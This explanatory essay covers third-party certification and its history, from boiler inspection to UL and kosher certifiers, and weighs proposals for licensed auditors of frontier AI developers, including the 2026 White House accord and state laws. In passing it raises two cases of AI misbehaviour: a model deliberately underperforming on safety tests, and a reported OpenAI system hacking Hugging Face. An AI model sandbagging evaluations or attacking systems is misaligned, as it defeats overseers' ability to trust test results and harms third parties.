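# Trusted third-party certification for AI developers with very large resources

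## What accredited third-party certification is

Accredited third-party certification lets people rely on something they cannot examine for themselves. An outside assessor examines a product, a process or a whole company against a written standard and, if it meets the standard, formally certifies it. A second body, often a government agency, checks that the assessor is competent and independent enough, and can withdraw the assessor's recognition. Versions of this arrangement have covered steam boilers and electrical goods for more than a century. Researchers and lawmakers now propose it for the few private companies that train the most capable AI systems. Some of these companies have more money, data and expert staff than the agencies that might regulate them.

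Accredited third-party certification is a form of conformity assessment. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the definition in ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for the field, which is a demonstration that a thing fulfils "specified requirements". A certificate therefore covers only the requirements that were specified. In the primer's example, if a standard covers only the cord of a coffee pot, the buyer learns nothing about the heating element from a certificate.

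### Five roles and a toaster oven

Every certification scheme has five roles: the body that writes the standard, the body that accredits assessors, the assessor, the company being assessed, and the people who rely on the result. One organization can hold more than one role, so it helps to check who holds each one. A toaster oven sold in the United States is a good example because all five are easy to identify.

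The standard, UL 1026, requires overheating protection on toaster ovens and requires pressure cookers to withstand five times their maximum design pressure, according to UL's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*. ULSE, a nonprofit in the same family of organizations as the testing company UL Solutions, writes the standard under rules that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves. These rules are meant to keep any one group from writing the standard to suit itself. ULSE's *ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025) limits each interest category to half of the deciding group and sets a target of a third.

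The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) accredits laboratories that certify electrical products used at work. The eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* lists the conditions. A laboratory needs suitable equipment, trained staff and written procedures, and it must inspect production at the factory. It must also be "completely independent" of employers who have to use tested equipment and of anyone who makes or sells the products it tests. OSHA can visit the laboratory. It publishes a preliminary finding and takes public comments for at least 30 days before granting recognition, which lasts five years. States can also require their own accreditation, as the Washington State Legislature does for any laboratory that certifies electrical products for sale in the state.

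Accreditors also need someone to vouch for them. Carnahan and Phelps explain that private accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with an international standard, sometimes with a review by peer organizations. The chain of trust ultimately ends in either a public authority or an organization's claim about itself.

The assessor is whichever recognized laboratory the manufacturer uses. OSHA recognizes each laboratory for a particular list of standards, and each has its own mark, so UL's competitors, such as Intertek, can certify ovens to a UL standard. A revision of UL 1026, published in March 2021 and effective in March 2023, changed the rules on touch controls. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2022) explained that Intertek's accreditation required it to recheck its existing reports against the new text.

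The remaining parties are the manufacturer and the people who rely on the mark. The manufacturer submits the oven, opens its factory to inspection and puts the laboratory's mark on the product once it has permission. Shoppers, employers, insurers and officials rely on the mark, and hardly any of them will ever read a test report. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, for example, requires all electrical equipment installed in a home or business to meet an accredited laboratory's safety standards.

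### Who assesses, and what they do

First, second and third parties are defined by their roles in a sale. In first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product and declares that it conforms. An AI company that publishes safety tests of its own model is doing first-party assessment, however thorough the tests. In second-party assessment, the buyer or user does the checking, as when a bank tries out a model before buying it. A third party is an independent body that, according to *Learn the Basics*, an archived NIST introduction, "has no interest in transactions between the two parties". In a chart of roles, ANSI allows manufacturers to test and inspect their own goods but reserves certification and accreditation for third parties, so under this usage a manufacturer cannot "self-certify".

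Third-party assessors vary in how independent they are. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) treats independence as a scale and asks who controls which systems are examined, what questions are asked, and how findings are disclosed. An outside firm whose client controls all three is still formally a third party, but its report deserves less confidence than one from an assessor who chose the questions and could publish the findings.

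Bogen also complains, fairly, that people in AI use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. The definitions below draw on Carnahan and Phelps and on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies. The examples are illustrative.

| Activity | What it does | For a toaster oven | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
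| Testing | Measures a characteristic by a set procedure, without certifying anything | Jam the thermostat and record the temperature | Run a fixed set of hacking tasks and record the score |
| Evaluation | Measures or analyzes a system, or the organization behind it, in any way | Study how ovens of this design fail | Study how far a model could help an attacker |
| Verification | Confirms whether one specific claim is true | Check the stated wattage | Check the stated amount of computing used in training |
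| Audit | Examines records and other evidence systematically against requirements | Go through the factory's quality records | Go through the records of who approved a release, and why |
| Certification | States formally, as a third party, that the thing meets the standard | The laboratory authorizes its mark | An assessor attests that the company meets a named standard |
| Accreditation | States formally that the assessor is competent | OSHA recognizes the laboratory | A public body licenses the assessor |

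A test report is therefore evidence for a certificate and should not be treated as one. The vocabulary is still changing. ISO (2020) added "verification", "impartiality" and "independence" to its list of terms only in the second edition. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly than the table does, to mean verification and evaluation with deep access to confidential information. They propose grading the result by assurance level, meaning how much confidence the work justifies.

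In certification, surveillance means repeating some of the checks after a certificate is issued so that it stays accurate. It can involve visiting the factory or buying certified goods from shops and testing them again.

### Boiler owners and fire insurers

Two of the world's best-known assessors began as private responses to a new and dangerous technology, but from different sides of it.

In Germany, private boiler inspection began with the boilers' owners. Prussia had made boiler inspections compulsory in 1856, assigning them first to the local police and then to surveyors and master builders. Most of these officials lacked the necessary expertise, according to TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine*, though TÜV Nord is not a neutral source because it descends from the private inspectors who replaced them. Mill owners and engineers in Manchester had already founded their own inspection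 association in 1855. In 1865, a boiler explosion at a brewery in Mannheim killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then set up a body to inspect and insure boilers, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* dates its founding to January 6, 1866. Boiler operators and shipping companies in Hamburg followed in 1869, and textile manufacturers in what is now Wuppertal in 1872.

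The state then handed its powers over in stages. In 1884 Rudolf Weinlig, the chief engineer of the Magdeburg association, persuaded Otto von Bismarck that the associations should issue operating permits and test new boilers as well as inspect old ones. The state also effectively adopted the associations' rules on materials and plate thickness. From 1900 the associations had legal authority over non-members' boilers too, and by then, TÜV Nord reports, 28 associations with 273 engineers were monitoring 89,000 boilers. The associations, which had started as voluntary clubs, now wrote standards, assessed boilers against them and decided who could operate. The Nazi government put them under central control in 1936 and renamed them *Technische Überwachungsvereine* (technical monitoring associations), or TÜV. They regained their autonomy after the war, and since 2002 other authorized bodies have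 been able to compete with them for boiler and elevator inspections.

Boilers did get safer. TÜV Rheinland, another descendant, counts 18 explosions among Germany's 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from about 3 per 10,000 boilers to 1. It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to inspection, because the associations also trained the workers who stoked the boilers, manufacturers were presumably building better ones, and there is no comparison group. Boiler owners also ran these associations, which is a little awkward for the modern theory, since OSHA's rule would not count them as independent. It probably helped that the boilers stood in the members' own factories, and that the Mannheim body, as an insurer, had to pay when one exploded.

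In the United States, the push for third-party certification came from insurers. In 1892, fire insurers considered refusing cover for the Chicago World's Fair, where miles of new electrical wiring ran close to walls of plaster and jute. They sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector working for Boston's fire underwriters, and wrote the policies partly based on his inspections. This account comes from Underwriters Laboratories' authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, Merrill stayed in Chicago and opened a testing bureau above a fire patrol station, with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional underwriters' organizations.

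Merrill's first official report, in March 1894, concerned asbestos paper sold as a fireproof and non-absorbent insulator. He found that it was fireproof but rejected the rest of the claim. In the following years, the laboratory and its allies in fire prevention helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The fire test was accurate, but it did not measure the effects of inhaling asbestos fibers, which were deadly.

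In 1906 the laboratory began labeling individual products, backing the labels with factory inspections as well as laboratory tests. In 1917 it separated its finances from the insurers and was funded by fees from manufacturers, who paid whether or not their products passed. About half of the products submitted in that period passed. By 1923 it was issuing fifty million labels a month, as many as in all of 1915.

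### When the thing assessed is an AI company

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Their definition includes companies that significantly extend an existing frontier model but excludes those that only build products on someone else's. They prefer to measure capability because it tracks risk more closely than computing power or spending does. Laws tend to use computing power, spending or revenue instead, perhaps because a company can tell in advance whether it meets such a threshold. In recent US laws and bills, an assessor that government has licensed or designated is called an independent verification organization (IVO).

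A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it identifies, measures and reduces severe risks from its models. Koivula and Tlaie note that several leading companies have one. It fits the five roles oddly, because if an assessor checks a developer against its own framework, the company under assessment has also written the standard. A developer can write its framework alone, whereas toaster makers get only some of the seats on the committee that writes their standard.

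AI systems also change far more often than appliances. A certified oven is supposed to stay the same, and factory inspections check that the maker hasn't changed it. When a revision about touch controls came in, the appliance industry had two years to adapt. AI developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, and users find new uses for them, so Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading "within days or weeks". They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get periodic deep reviews, a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest.

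Frontier AI also has no long-established standard comparable to UL 1026, which is in its sixth edition, dating from 2012, and whose latest revision in ANSI's *Standard for Electric Household Cooking and Food Serving Appliances* (2026) deals mostly with pressure cookers. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When a developer does let assessors see non-public information, it typically does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The lack of a long-settled standard need not by itself prevent certification from succeeding. Merrill had none either, and he used to sit up at night checking his early sprinkler reports page by page for fear that engineers in the East would criticize them harshly. But he could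 burn as many sprinklers, lamps and wires as he liked in his laboratory while he learned.

Anyone who doubts an oven's certificate can buy the oven and test it. Outsiders can't check a frontier developer this way because they don't have the evidence, which includes the internals of its models, its training processes, the minutes of its safety decisions and interviews with its staff. Some of this is confidential to protect trade secrets, and some for safety, since a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could itself help them make one. People who rely on the certification therefore have to trust the assessor more than an oven buyer does, and they have fewer ways to catch a mistake. A capable enough model might also deliberately underperform on a test, a problem that doesn't arise with appliances.

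The last difference is that an AI model can do harm even if it has no customers, whereas a toaster oven cannot hurt the public until somebody sells it. Someone might steal the model, or it might misbehave when the developer's own staff use it inside the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers might use certain dangerous systems only internally, so tests of public products would miss them. The boiler is a better comparison here because it stood inside the factory, among the workers, and the inspector had to go to it.

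Some existing certifications cover a whole organization. Carnahan and Phelps call this management system certification, and ISO 27001, for information security, is a common example. Auditors compare a company's documented procedures with the standard and keep checking that the company follows them. But good procedures do not ensure that a model is safe, and a good score on one model is little evidence about the company's other models or about who can copy them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the AI systems, the computing hardware and the company's governance together.

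## Why outside assessors might constrain firms richer than their regulators

The outside assessor of a frontier developer will usually be far smaller and poorer than the company it examines. The argument for relying on one anyway is that governments can compel companies to submit to checks but struggle to carry out the checks themselves. Licensing would let governments delegate that work to private specialists, who can do it but have no power to compel companies on their own. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

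### The argument step by step

Agencies have less money than the companies they might oversee. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) notes that the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in 2017, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. The comparison is loose, because the foundation doesn't regulate anyone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a closer example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had support from both parties in Congress, yet the bureau has had outdated computer systems and too little money, and it faced a possible budget cut when Ball wrote. Ball infers that Congress might underfund even a well-designed AI regulator that both parties wanted.

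The claim that government agencies can't hire experts is weaker. Their pay scales are rigid and their hiring is slow, but Ball concedes in a footnote that the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, which test advanced models, had by most accounts recruited capable experts. Ball therefore doesn't count talent among the problems specific to government.

Governments can sometimes act quickly. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023, revised until 2026), a longer version of the 2019 proposal, describes a Chinese standard from 2024. The standard tests a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of the systems. A government can write a fixed test like this quickly, but companies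 can soon learn to pass it.

If a legislature instead made companies publish more, the public would still struggle to judge them, because much of the important evidence is confidential and the rest needs expert interpretation. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, often leave out how the tests worked and sometimes don't name the outside testers. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the company softened an unwelcome result.

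Companies know far more about their own models than outsiders do, but they also want to release those models. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or approve a model early to meet a launch date. They add that close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts even without this pressure, so an honest company also benefits from an outsider's questions.

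Private assessors can charge fees, pay enough to hire specialists, and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Hadfield and Clark especially want them to invent tools. An assessor of self-driving cars, for instance, might run its own machine-learning system on vehicle data to spot behavior that makes crashes more likely. Banking offers a partial precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, new reporting rules created a demand for automated compliance that private vendors largely met.

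In AI, this supply has been slow to appear. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed assessors, held a workshop in February 2026. In its summary, *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, panelists reported that industry demand for independent assessment was too weak and that venture capitalists were hesitant to invest. The banking vendors had customers because the law required banks to report. Without a similar requirement, it isn't obvious who would pay AI assessors enough for them to compete with developers for staff.

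Finally, government keeps control by deciding what counts as safe. Hadfield and Clark worry about leaving this to industry. They bought the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, for about $2,500, on terms that forbade sharing them. ISO's committees consist mostly of engineers from companies that will use the standards, yet the standards cover subjects such as bias, which legislatures and courts normally handle. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licensed assessors work out how to achieve it. Government then measures the results and can suspend or revoke the license of an assessor that falls short.

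Judging safety by counting harms suits cars better than frontier AI, because officials can count crashes but can't wait to count biological attacks. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark propose that a public expert group license testing companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. The group would set the standard for high confidence and keep revising it. But this takes the same expertise that government supposedly lacks, and Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still have to recruit technical staff. They also suggest that overseeing five or ten assessors might be easier than overseeing 1,000 companies. But only a few companies develop frontier AI, so government would save little work.

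Hadfield and Clark give two examples of what happens when government neglects this job. Before the 2008 crisis, credit rating agencies had protection from liability for their mistakes and no formal government oversight. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate.

### Who sets the standards, and who must join

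In Hadfield and Clark's proposed "regulatory market", government sets the outcomes and companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. A developer could switch regulators to get a lower price or a more efficient process, but it shouldn't be able to shop for lower safety, because every regulator must meet the same public outcomes to keep its license. The regulators could impose requirements and, with government authorization, collect fines. One regulator could hold licenses from several countries, each with its own goals, which would spare developers a separate inspection regime in every market. The 2019 version of the proposal used commercial drones as its main example and suggested that voluntary industry efforts might come before government oversight. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so he would be on the regulated side of this market.

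Borrowing a distinction from the economist Friedrich Hayek, Ball wants rules for how society solves AI problems and is wary of fixing the goals in advance. Ball also objects to treating regulation as a government monopoly, since competing private bodies could try different methods and the better methods might spread. A government commission would license these bodies mainly on technical competence and wouldn't have broad power to make rules. The private bodies would write the standards and audit each developer once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would get some protection from lawsuits. The bodies would oversee companies rather than individual models, because Ball expects developers to update models almost weekly, which would make it impractical to regulate each one.

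Fathom's version of the independent verification organization (IVO) gives government a larger role than Ball's does. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state sets the outcomes after hearing from the public, IVOs write the technical criteria, and companies take part voluntarily. By June 2026 Fathom no longer wanted the whole scheme to be voluntary. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for compulsory assessment of catastrophic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system, and keeps the voluntary scheme for ordinary harm to people and property. It also compares other proposals, noting that Anthropic's plan and a draft federal bill would have a government center set safety outcomes, while OpenAI would have the center set only the method of auditing.

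Brundage and colleagues are more interested in giving auditors deep access to companies than in creating a market of regulators. Their auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards for them, subject to final government approval. It would be modeled on the US board that inspects the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should take part, but they don't settle on a general legal requirement. They would start with government purchasing.

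| Proposal | Who decides what is safe enough | Who devises the detailed tests | Must developers join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government | Competing licensed regulators | Yes |
| Ball | Licensed private bodies, though lawmakers could add targets later | The same private bodies | No |
| Fathom | Government | Licensed IVOs | Yes for catastrophic risks, otherwise no |
| Brundage and colleagues | A mix of law, industry practice and company commitments | Auditors, under an oversight body's standards | Left open, with government purchasing as the start |

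The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it seems, because they come from overlapping groups of people. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when writing the 2025 paper and names Hadfield and Clark as a main inspiration. Brundage's many coauthors include Ball and a member of Fathom.

### Where a small assessor gets its power

An assessor can write a critical report, refuse a certificate or walk away, but these actions don't hurt a developer unless someone else responds to them. Brundage and colleagues note that today's evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so a developer that dislikes its assessor can stop cooperating. The assessor's power has to come from elsewhere, and the possible sources differ a lot in how well they would constrain a very rich company.

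A rich enough company can treat a fine as a cost, but it can't pay its way around a law that forbids it to release a model without a certificate. Such a law would work on any company that obeys it. But the company can also lobby over what the law says, and Hadfield and Clark admit that their regulatory model can't make up for a lack of political will.

Another weak point in Ball's scheme is that a government that cared about the AI industry might not dare to revoke a private body's license. Revocation, which Ball calls a blunt instrument, removes legal protection from all of the body's clients. This should discourage developers from crowding into the most lenient body, but if one body had certified most of the leading developers, revoking its license would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

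Courts can constrain a rich company by ordering it to stop a release, which works much as a licensing law does, or by making it pay damages. Wealth can increase the pressure from damages suits, since plaintiffs prefer defendants who can pay. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it was to blame. But most such cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom rule on what a careful developer should have done. And where the reward for certification is protection from lawsuits, a developer that isn't much afraid of lawsuits has little reason to seek it.

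Insurers had power over the Chicago World's Fair because the fair needed fire insurance, but a company with enough cash can often go without insurance and pay for its own losses. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making liability insurance compulsory, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when they judge a developer's risks. That might work well for frequent, moderate losses, but insurers have no claims history for the rarest and worst outcomes. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help more with the risks of using AI systems than with the deeply uncertain risks of developing new frontier models.

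Large customers can refuse to buy an unassessed model, and a government buying for its hospitals or armed forces could make assessment a condition of sale. This would matter to a developer that competes for such contracts. But Brundage and colleagues point out that some frontier developers don't sell to government, and that some, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., put little emphasis on selling to businesses or even on releasing products. Customers also mostly want to know whether a model will work for them, and have less reason to pay for checks on whether it might help someone attack a third party.

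Public opinion can be powerful after an accident. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008 as a case in which distrust spread from the guilty companies to others and lasted for years. This gives every developer a reason to want its rivals inspected, but a weaker reason to volunteer for inspection itself, because a careless company bears only part of the damage it does to the industry's reputation.

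Whether certification can constrain a developer that needs neither customers nor insurance depends almost entirely on the law. Private certifiers have sometimes been effective with much less legal backing in industries that depend on their customers.

### What kosher food adds

*Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, by the legal scholar Timothy Lytton, examines fire safety and kosher food. In both fields, political opposition and scarce resources frustrated government regulators, but private certifiers became reliable. Kosher food is the more surprising success. Lytton cites an estimate that more than half of the meat sold as kosher in New York City in 1925 wasn't kosher. *Kosher Certification* (Food Safety News, 2013) recounts how a new kind of independent certifying agency appeared from the 1950s and made kosher certification one of the most reliable private systems in any industry. By 2013,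 the United States had more than 300 private kosher certifiers, according to *Is That Kosher* (The American Interest, 2013).

The certifiers' power over food companies came from shoppers. The Cato Institute quotes a market analyst's estimate that certification accounts for 2 to 20 percent of a typical product's sales, which can be millions of dollars for a leading brand. Some shoppers also check the certifiers' work. They notice when a product labeled milk-free lists a dairy ingredient, and they tell each other which certifiers to trust, so certifiers compete on reliability. The certifiers also watch each other. *In Kosher, We Trust?*, The Forward's review of Lytton's work, explains that they rely on one another's certification of ingredients, so one agency's mistake can end up in another's product. Lytton adds that a shared sense of mission helps rival certifiers agree on common standards.

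Private inspection has also failed badly in the same industry. The American Interest reports that after an outbreak, federal inspectors found dead rodents, holes in the roofs and pools of stagnant water at two food production facilities. Private inspection had produced a rating of "Superior". Presumably few shoppers had heard of this rating or used it to choose their food.

Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that made kosher certification work. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too, so assessors further down the chain would have a reason to care about each other's work. But users can't spot a faulty certificate by reading a label, and an assessor with only a handful of possible clients can't easily afford to lose one for being strict. Lytton also picked his two cases because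 they were reliable, so they show that private certifiers can do better than a frustrated agency, but not how often they do.

### The case for public inspectors

If government needs its own experts to supervise assessors, it could send those experts directly to the developers. Public inspectors wouldn't depend on the companies for business. A legislature could give them the power to enter premises and demand records, and they would answer to elected officials without a private firm in between. This is practical because there are few companies. Even Ball, who opposes a central regulator, thinks their small number lets government keep track of frontier development without a massive increase in its capacity. The United States already embeds overseers in nuclear power plants and in the largest financial institutions.

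Government testers have a good record so far. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found problems in models before release and that the developers then fixed them. Brundage and colleagues cite this as evidence for outside assessment in general, but it is better evidence for assessment by governments. They also want their proposed overseer of auditors to pay more than government salaries. A legislature could presumably allow a government inspectorate to do the same.

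Ball fears that any group whose income AI threatens could use a central regulator to obstruct the technology. Lawyers or doctors, for example, might lobby it to require that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with their work. The fear is reasonable, but the same groups could lobby the commission that licenses private assessors. Ball would keep that commission's powers narrow, but a legislature could do the same for a central inspectorate.

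Ball also expects companies to be more open with a neutral private body than with an agency that might use their secrets against them. There is little evidence for this so far. Brundage and colleagues report that some of the few experiments in giving evaluators deeper access, including to internal documents, have been with the government institutes. Companies may have given this access because those institutes couldn't punish them.

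Hadfield and Clark doubt that salaried public engineers would have the incentives or the freedom to invent new methods of oversight. They may be right in the long run, but the market for assessment is small, so private inventors have had little chance so far to prove them right.

The reply that seems hardest to answer is that inspecting developers would give government still more power. Government will already write the rules, enforce them and run national security policy, and Brundage and colleagues would rather not have it do the inspections too. A government that wants a model for its own military may not be a neutral judge of whether the model is safe.

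A Congress that underfunded a government inspectorate would probably also underfund the office that checks private assessors. The assessors would then keep working with nobody supervising them, roughly as the credit rating agencies did before 2008.

In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Lytton suggests that the most important question may be how to combine private certification with government regulation. For frontier AI, the sensible combination is probably a public team that can test models itself, especially for weapons risks, and repeat some of the private assessors' work. Private assessors could then carry out broader and more frequent examinations inside the companies, where their numbers and flexibility would help most.

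## Choosing between voluntary, rewarded and compulsory assessment

Lawmakers who want outside assessors to examine frontier developers can ask the companies to volunteer, reward them for taking part, or require them to. American politicians tried all three in 2026. The choice largely determines which companies are assessed at all.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Under its main promises, each company will set up "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open whether these steps could later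 become law.

The companies under assessment largely wrote the terms of the voluntary accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. The accord fits on one page and contains no penalties. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies didn't sign and can't be required to, because the accord is voluntary.

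The companies that did sign had several reasons. Earlier in the year an OpenAI system had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some developers were calling for a slower pace. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the pact a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress was deadlocked over. Signing let a company point to an outside check without accepting a regulator. It also required little extra effort, since the companies had already taken some of the steps or promised to, as Rugaber and colleagues note.

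The companies got their first deadlines on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They have until January 31, 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, and will "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

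An auditor normally checks a company against an existing standard, but under the accord a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standard, which it writes itself. The company could keep every promise in the accord by hiring a friendly firm, giving it a narrow question and letting the work run for years.

It isn't clear who would act if a company broke its word outright. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a company that deceives the public with a broken promise, but Duball notes that Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors. Trump also told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which is roughly what the external auditors will have to do.

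Critics doubted that companies would police themselves well. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. An outside auditor might have raised the same concerns more forcefully, but the accord also lets a company ignore its auditor.

A scheme can also be less voluntary than it looks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that a separate federal program for testing models, announced in June 2026, is not really "voluntary" when the administration punishes companies that refuse its requests. It sees the export controls that the administration used against Anthropic as a threat to other developers. Such pressure might bring in a reluctant company, but no company can know in advance what will satisfy the government, and the pressure can disappear when the politics change.

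The accord does have the advantage of speed. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing, at least a year before the first compulsory audits under any American state law.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

A reward gives companies a reason to accept assessment while leaving them free to refuse. Protection from lawsuits is an obvious reward, because developers worry about being sued. Duball reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face hack.

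Connecticut has a pilot program for IVOs. California's SB 813 is more instructive because its early drafts offered a large reward, while the enacted law offers hardly any.

In an early version of the bill, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage, and the model was certified when the harm occurred, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care. The person suing could still have overturned this rebuttable presumption with evidence.

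Suppose an AI system that runs a warehouse's heating starts a fire. The owner would normally have to show that the developer was careless. Under the early draft, the owner would have had to show this despite a certificate from a state-designated body, while the developer held most of the useful evidence. The owner would also have had no say in choosing the certifier.

Whether the presumption of care is fair depends on how reliable the certificate is. If certified developers really are careful, the presumption saves everyone a long argument and gives other developers a reason to be careful too. But if the certifier is lax, the injured person bears the loss from its mistake. A state that offers the presumption before it knows how well the assessors work therefore puts injured people's claims at risk.

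The legislature dropped the presumption and a later plan for a state AI safety commission, and gave the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. The Senate agreed to the final text 37–0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. Articles from before that date may describe the bill as dead. Some newer pages are also unreliable. For example, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints the enacted text correctly, but the summary above it still describes the abandoned commission.

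Under the enacted law, nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. Failing to meet one of the law's standards doesn't by itself make a company liable. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of those standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can tell the court about its audit, and the court decides how much weight to give it.

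That reward is small, since a court might well have let a developer bring up a good audit anyway. A developer could still volunteer to reassure customers or prepare for a stricter law, but SB 813 itself gives it little reason to hurry. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on January 1. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for designating IVOs, so for much of 2027 there may be no designated IVO to hire.

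SB 813 is now closer to a voluntary scheme with official recognition for assessors. A reward big enough to attract a rich developer probably has to take something valuable from someone else, and the early drafts would have taken it from injured people. Preference in government purchasing would avoid this problem, but it would only attract developers that want government contracts.

### Laws that require an assessment

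Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, and to update it and undergo an independent third-party audit every year. It also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. This description comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and commented on the Illinois bill's wording. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, which gives companies time to put their frameworks into practice first.

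New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A company can meet these duties without an annual outside audit. Two other New York bills, S10373 and A11636, concern verification. If they haven't become law when the legislature's two-year term ends at the close of 2026, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

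The European Union combines compulsory duties with an optional way of meeting them. Under the EU AI Act (2024), companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. These duties applied to new models from August 2, 2025, and the Act allowed the European Commission to enforce them from August 2, 2026. The Act doesn't require every developer to hire an outside assessor, but the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

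Companies may sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. A company that refuses to sign still has its duties under the Act and must satisfy the Commission in some other way, so refusing the code is less attractive than refusing the White House accord.

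At the federal level, the United States has only a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). LegiScan's September record showed no further action. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

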